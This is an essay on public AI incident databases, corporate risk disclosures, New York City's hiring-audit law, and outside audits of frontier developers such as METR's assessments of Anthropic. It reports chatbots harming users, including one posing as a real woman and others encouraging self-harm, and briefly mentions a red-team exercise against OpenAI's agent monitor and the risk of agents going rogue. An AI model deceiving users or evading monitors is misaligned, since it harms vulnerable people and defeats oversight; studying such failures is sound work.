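Companies send most mandatory incident reports to officials in confidence, so everyone else has to learn about AI's harms from public databases. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). The AIAAIC Repository is named for what it collects, "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. All three accept cases of harm that broke no law, but they are built to record events rather than rules such as Meta's chatbot standards.

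### What counts as an incident

The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system and affecting people, property or the environment. According to the database's editorial guide, they do not independently check every factual claim. An entry therefore requires neither proof nor a broken law. The database's slides from a May 2026 workshop, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), explain why the project chose the term "incident". "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" would have excluded intended harms, while "vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" were "not event-y". As a result, the database can include a chatbot that did exactly what its makers allowed, but it has little room for the document that allowed it.

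Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the definitions. The OECD requires actual harm, direct or indirect, of one of four kinds:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

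Only the third kind of harm in the OECD's definition of an incident mentions the law. The OECD lists events that could plausibly lead to such harm separately, as hazards. AIAAIC defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. A policy that has been in force for two years would hardly count as sudden under that definition, though the scandal after it leaks might.

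Experts still disagree about whether near misses count as incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count them, but acknowledge that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. Sidhu and colleagues list two other open problems that matter more for lawful harm: when an incident begins and ends, and how to count harm from one model that is spread across many people.

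*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AIID and the OECD monitor find their material differently. The AIID depends on volunteers, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most submitted articles they had read, and human editors decided what to do with each one. The OECD monitor takes groups of related articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them. It processes four days of news at a time, so an article published a week later can create a second entry for the same event. Duplicates partly explain why the paper's count has 1,460 incidents in the AIID but 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor.

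### How two databases filed Meta's standards

The OECD monitor recorded Reuters' disclosure as an incident titled *Meta AI Chatbots Allowed Harmful Interactions with Children and Spread Misinformation*. Its AI-written explanation gives two reasons. The first is that inappropriate conversations with minors violate rights, though the explanation doesn't name a right or a law. The second is the death of a man who had been talking to a Meta chatbot. Reuters had reported that the man, who was 76 and cognitively impaired, fell while hurrying to meet the chatbot, which had told him it was a real woman.

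His death was a serious harm, but it doesn't show what effect the passage about children had. If Reuters had published the standards without the story of his death, the monitor might have classified them as a hazard, even though the rules and the number of children exposed to them would have been the same.

The AI Incident Database's editors attached the Reuters story to *Incident 1040* as a second report instead of opening a new entry for the standards. That incident covers the Wall Street Journal's tests of the same chatbots and is dated April 26, 2025, the day of the Journal's article. This sensibly avoids counting the same harm twice, but the entry's title is about companions that users created, so someone looking for harmful company rules could easily miss it. Software has also classified the incident's main cause as "AI" and its intent as "Unintentional". The software may have processed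 only the Journal's tests, and Meta does call the passage on children an error, but "Unintentional" is still a strange label for behaviour that the company's lawyers had approved.

An ongoing practice can get its own entry. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents about scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. The OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025) records that Meta's systems blocked an advertisement only when they rated it 95% likely to be fraudulent, and classifies the result as actual harm. The AIID's list of incidents involving *Meta* also has an entry, Incident 1268. The list includes the review of intimate images from Meta's smart glasses by contractors in Kenya, a practice much like Project Lily.

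The dates are less useful. Incident 1268 is dated to when the public learned of Meta's practice, which doesn't show how long Meta had been following it. The AIID dates Facebook's alleged failure to control hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar to August 15, 2018, about a year after the army's worst attacks on them. A plot of incidents by month therefore partly reflects when journalists published.

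Publicity can also create new entries. In May 2026 the monitor added an entry titled *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation* (OECD, 2026), which describes harms that Reuters had exposed the year before.

How a policy is classified depends heavily on whether someone has measured its effects. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026) classifies Meta's looser moderation as an incident because a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, had measured a rise in threats and harassment against American lawmakers. The monitor listed Meta's replacement of human moderators with AI as a hazard in the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), yet its note on one of the articles says that the story meets neither definition. A harmful policy that no researcher has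 studied may get no entry, or a weaker label than a milder policy that someone has studied.

### Counting harm without knowing how many people use a system

Slow and scattered harms are the least likely to enter a news-based database. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has described the pattern. Such a model could also be lawful in many places.

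Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because the number of entries depends on how often people report harm, how many people use the system and how often each use goes wrong. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to 33%.

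The databases could not have shown this. Matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AIID and from 8 to 77 in the OECD monitor. After removing duplicates and general stories from the OECD's 77, Mengesha and colleagues were left with three individual cases. The AIID's 12 entries ranged from single suicides to reports covering thousands of conversations, so their total means little.

The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, including companion apps that may be riskier for teenagers. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they gave a 59% chance that use was growing while each conversation became safer, and a 10% chance that conversations were becoming more dangerous. The remaining 31% was inconclusive. But the method shows what information is missing, and companies hold most of it. Judging Meta's rule on romantic chats, for example,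 would require knowing how many children talked to the chatbots and how often the conversation turned romantic.

### What companies told their investors

Listed companies in the United States have to describe some of their risks in public filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can be liable if these filings mislead investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the filings had warned of the kinds of harm that the databases later recorded.

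The SEC's test is financial materiality, under which a company must disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under impact materiality, a company must disclose risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost the company money. The EU's sustainability reporting rules use double materiality, which combines the two, though none of the rules' ten topics is specifically about AI.

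Allmendinger and colleagues gathered 9,001 incidents dating from January 2016 to September 2026 from the three databases, along with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each incident's record and the articles it cited, then assigned the incident one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or false information. It labelled the AI passages in the companies' risk warnings the same way. An incident counted as disclosed if a company that had provided or deployed the system named the same risk type in its filings. Most incidents involved no company that files with the SEC. For 1,901 incidents, there were suitable filings both before and after the event.

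In 845 of these incidents (44.5%), the company had named the risk type beforehand and named it again in its next filing. In 99 (5.2%) it named the risk type only afterwards, and in 950 (50%) it named it neither before nor after. In the other seven, the company had named the risk type beforehand but later dropped it. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%).

The 50% figure is an average over a decade. The undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies began to warn about AI after the release of ChatGPT. They were seldom reacting to their own mistakes. Of the 972 times a company added a new risk type to its filings, only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at that company.

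Disclosure also depended heavily on the type of harm. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms. These are damage to public information, large-scale disinformation and surveillance, and concentration of power. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about "harmful content" when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. Changes to Google's search algorithms the same month cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet did not name such a risk in its filings before or afterwards.

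Allmendinger and colleagues think that companies report a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. Victims of discrimination or privacy violations can complain or sue, but damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim. If they are right, filings will tend to omit lawful harm, because it brings no fines and few successful lawsuits. This is plausible, but the study did not record whether each incident broke a law.

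Some cases fit the explanation less well. In 2018 a robot at an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Injured workers can claim compensation, yet Amazon named no AI harm in its filings before or after the incident. The cost was probably too small to matter to Amazon's investors.

The 2% figure also depends on how finely the risks are divided. The table gives the share of incidents whose risk was not named in the filings, at three levels of detail.

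| A filing counts if it names | All incidents | System failures | Social system harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Any risk in the same one of seven broad domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Allmendinger and colleagues prefer the 24 types because, with broader domains, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as a warning about damage to public information in general. That is a good reason, and social system harms do worse at every level, but the gap is much smaller with the broader domains.

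The coding seems reasonably reliable. A human coder labelled 100 of the incidents, and agreement with Claude was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A smaller Claude model checked a tenth of the incidents, although two models from one company may make the same mistakes. The matching was generous to companies because it accepted general statements as disclosure. In a sample of 94 incidents that counted as disclosed both before and after, Claude judged that 43 relied on such a statement, for example Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed".

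A larger limitation is that the study leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. A missing warning also doesn't mean that a company broke securities law, since something can do terrible harm to its victims without mattering much to shareholders.

The study came close to measuring lawful harm, because its coding instructions separate harm caused by misuse from harm caused by the use the provider intended, including harm from the system's errors or design. Intended use can still be unlawful, however. A nudification app does what its maker intends, and it is now illegal in the EU. The paper doesn't report the overall share of incidents in either category, though its public dataset has a field for this. It does place 43% of the 9,001 incidents in a domain called "malicious actors and misuse", but that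 domain includes systems that may have worked as intended, such as mass surveillance tools.

Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to make companies pay for harming people, for instance through fines, so that investors will care about the harm too. But a regulator generally cannot fine a company that has broken no rule. If the harm is lawful, legislators would have to change the law first or require companies to disclose their impact on other people.

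### Recording rules as well as events

The databases might be more useful for studying lawful harm if they included a field for the legal status of the conduct when it took place and a separate type of record for policies.

The AIID's editors could record allegations of illegality, as they already do with allegations of harm. A legality field would list the law allegedly broken, the jurisdiction and any court ruling. For Meta's standards, the editors might note that Reuters identified no specific violation. A legislator could then search for serious harms where nobody had identified a law that was broken.

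People might misread a blank field, because it could mean either that the conduct was lawful or that nobody had checked. Companies would be tempted to quote it as proof of innocence. Editors would also have to keep updating old entries as courts ruled on them.

An early classification scheme at the AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded whether each incident had caused harm or was a near miss. It listed 44 incidents as "unclear/unknown", 41 as "harm caused" and 15 as "near miss". Sidhu and colleagues report that none of the AIID's classification schemes covers the whole database. Legal status is even harder to establish than harm or a near miss, so editors should probably fill in a legal-status field only when a source discusses the law.

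The case for policy records is stronger. The AI Incident Database already has a second category, the "issue", for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. Meta's standards could have been recorded as an issue if they had leaked before anyone knew of a victim. But a rule no longer fits that category once it is known to have hurt somebody, even though it may stay in force long afterward. The CVE system in computer security is a better model. It gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, whether or not anyone has exploited it, and investigators can link many attacks to one flaw.

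A policy record could work in a similar way. It would contain the rule's text, the product it covered, its start and end dates, and links to any incidents it contributed to. The AIID has had some of this before. *Why We Need to Know More*, a comparison of three databases, lists beginning and ending dates among the AIID's fields. If Meta's standards had had a single record, the Pulitzer story would have been another source for that entry.

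Policy records would also help explain why incidents happen. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that databases built on public information usually lack the evidence needed to identify causes. They mainly mean AI agents' activity logs, but internal rules can be equally revealing. In *15th August 2025*, a post about the Meta leak, Willison (2025) called such documents "some of the best documentation out there" on how these systems can be expected to behave.

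Volunteers could not record every rule at every AI company, so editors would need a threshold, such as a credible report that a rule caused or could cause serious harm. The collection would still overrepresent companies whose employees leak, unless more companies had to publish their rules. Rules should be counted separately from incidents, because combining them would make the totals even harder to interpret.

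A list of events would include the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and a policy record would add that OpenAI was assessing violent threats by target, means and timing when employees reviewed the shooter's account, and that it replaced this test after the attack. If OpenAI later tightened the test again and this became public, the policy record would include that change too, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

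## What auditors measure against

An incident database editor would not have to decide whether OpenAI's old test for calling the police was any good before filing it. But companies and governments hire auditors to reach a verdict, which requires a criterion to compare the facts with. Accountants who audit a company's books, for example, check whether the accounts follow published accounting rules, not whether the managers run the company well.

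An AI auditor can measure a company against the law, the company's own commitments, or an outside standard of harm or risk. Suppose a company's chatbot writes extreme fasting plans for any adult who asks, and an internal study predicts that this will lead to 20 hospital admissions a year. If no law forbids the practice and the company's rules allow it, careful and honest audits against either of the first two standards would find nothing wrong. The company could then advertise two clean audits while people kept going to hospital. Only an auditor who assessed how badly the product hurts people would have to report the predicted admissions.

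Some AI audits already use a standard of risk. In October 2026 METR, the non-profit that helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. They tested whether the monitoring worked, regardless of what the law or OpenAI's promises required. Earlier that year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But there is no agreed scale for such a risk, so another team could look at the same evidence and reach a different verdict.

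### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An independent auditor must have examined the software for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor cannot have helped build the software or have a financial interest in it, but the employer can choose and pay the auditor.

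The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio. A group's impact ratio is the share of its members that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 40% of the most-selected group and 20% of another, the second group's ratio is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. The law requires ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these.

Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. The tool in the example would have to select 32% of the second group to reach that level. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply with it. An employer that skips the audit violates it, even if its tool treats every group equally.

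A low ratio does not by itself make an employer liable for discrimination. If five people from each group apply and the tool picks two from one and one from the other, the ratio is again 0.5, but this could easily be chance. Under federal civil rights law, an employer can also defend a tool with a low ratio by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. A rejected applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory method that the employer refused to adopt. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, though applicants can still sue.

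A good ratio is not very reassuring either, because it covers only the groups the auditor is required to compare. The table shows three hypothetical tools whose owners have all published their audits.

| What the tool does | Lowest published ratio | Complies with Local Law 144? | Could it break discrimination law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects 40% of one racial group and 20% of another | 0.5 | Yes | Yes, unless the employer can justify it |
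| Selects 30% of every racial group and of each sex, but 40% of people under 40 and 10% of older people | 1.0 | Yes | Possibly, for age discrimination |
| Selects 30% of applicants at random | 1.0 | Yes | Probably not |

The second tool gets a perfect score because the city does not require ratios for age or disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley invite other rejected applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination suit against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications. Workday denies discriminating. The third tool is fair in one sense but turns away most of the best candidates for no reason.

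### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues tested the law by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. Roughly, the tool's output has to be the only factor, count for more than any other factor or overrule a human decision. An employer that thinks its recruiters give the score less weight than an interview can decide that it needs no audit, and it does not have to tell anyone. A missing report could therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, that it uses one outside the law's scope or that it is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues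 call this "null compliance", and they do not conclude that the roughly 95% of employers without a report broke the law.

Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been good, but an employer that got a bad result could also stop using the tool or have its lawyers decide that the law did not apply. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain the pattern, though their data are not enough to show whether it does.

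In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants seldom know that software rejected them. Those who do complain may not get through, since three quarters of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

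The comptroller also used the law as the standard, checking whether the city enforced it. Perfect enforcement would have led employers to publish more ratios, but it would not have required them to improve those ratios.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Frontier developers have no equivalent of the impact ratio. The most detailed outside assessment of a frontier developer so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

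METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

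METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

The public evidence is weaker than the headline finding suggests. Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR also relied on evidence that it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at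 removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a respectable reason, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's decision to drop another part of the project midway, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, is harder to excuse. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so nobody outside the company knows whether the result would have embarrassed it.

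### A factor of just under two

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examines a report Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

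An auditor checking only for literal accuracy could have approved the public sentence, since 1.97 is less than 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for this kind of acceleration.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold by then. In the fasting example, the company followed its own rules and people were hurt. Here the danger seemed low, but it was unclear whether the company had applied its own rule correctly. An auditor who checked only the danger, or only whether the company followed its rules, would have missed one of METR's two findings.

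Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny helped, though Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion by itself.

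METR had been blunter in May, when it reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Part of the case rested on a staff survey, which METR thought had little value as evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. An auditor can make this kind of criticism without choosing an acceptable level of risk, because it concerns whether the company's evidence supports its claim.

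### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to hire outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. By December 31, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set January dates for board reviews. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task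 Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

The auditors are due a month before the standards, and little is known about what the auditors will measure against. The White House's phrase "monitor model safety" could mean checking that a company obeys the law, that it follows its own safety framework or that its models are unlikely to hurt anyone. An auditor hired early could help to write sensible standards. But a company could also pick an auditor whose usual methods suit it, and then argue for standards that match. The White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

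In September Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, had warned against "putting the cart before the horse" in this way. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the danger. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, testing hypotheses about risk and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Shared standards could then develop from what they learn.

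This argument is persuasive about loss of control, where the science is young. It applies less well to the harms in the Meta and fasting examples, because counting hospital admissions or recognizing that a chatbot is flirting with a child requires no new science.

### Should auditors judge lawful harm?

If an unelected auditor, such as METR or an accountancy firm, fails a product that the law allows, it has in effect made a rule without giving the people affected a say. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 would probably see this as another way for private opinion to replace legislation.

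An auditor can report a harm without forbidding the practice that causes it. Financial auditors already do something similar. An American company can be running out of money even if its accounts follow every rule, so its auditor must say if there is substantial doubt that it will survive the next year. The warning tells investors something that correct accounts might not make obvious, but it does not force the company to close.

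AI auditors could have a similar duty to report gaps in the rules. If they found a serious harm that neither the law nor the company's commitments covered, they would describe the practice, give the evidence and explain why no rule applied. At Meta, for example, an auditor would have had to list the chatbot standards themselves as a problem. Legislators could then decide what to do. Auditors might report minor problems to protect themselves from blame, so the duty would need a threshold, such as evidence of physical injury or of harm to children.

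Even a duty like this requires someone to decide what counts as harm. People disagree about whether contractors who read ChatGPT prompts harm users who never find out. Publishing the criteria before the audit would let companies and the public object in advance and stop an auditor from inventing a standard after seeing the results, though it would not end such disputes. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second auditor can repeat a test only if the first has said exactly what it measured.

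The criteria should probably be limited to injuries that nearly everyone regards as bad. Asking an auditor to certify that a chatbot is politically fair would turn the audit into a political argument. Local Law 144 limits the auditor's power in another way, by requiring a measurement and letting others judge it. Its weakness is that employers largely decide for themselves whether the requirement applies to them. A law for chatbots could avoid this by naming the products it covers.

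### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client has a reason to be lenient, and leniency is easier to hide when the criterion is vague. The auditor would have to lie to report a ratio of 0.5 as 0.8, but could make a worrying risk seem acceptable with a slight change of emphasis. Independence therefore matters more for audits of harm than for audits against a fixed rule.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In the November assessment, it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague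 without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. METR also has its own funding, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Its two critical reviews suggest that it isn't captive. But it still needs Anthropic to grant it access, and it acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

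An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' reports can depend on how the auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at about half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

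AI regulators could easily copy the common fund. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can assess a frontier model. The experiment also started with a numerical pollution limit. Better incentives led auditors to report honestly whether a factory met the limit, but their reports could not have shown whether it was strict enough to protect the people living nearby.

Publishing the evidence is another check, since it lets outsiders judge the auditor as well as the company. Cotra thinks this would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Anthropic's redactions show the limits of publication, since some of the evidence could help competitors. Giving evidence to more people also creates security risks. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers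 reached nothing sensitive.

Officials could read audit reports that the public cannot see. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should want to see METR's full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. If an auditor had found a serious harm that no rule covered, a subpoena would also give the evidence to lawmakers, who could write a rule to cover it.
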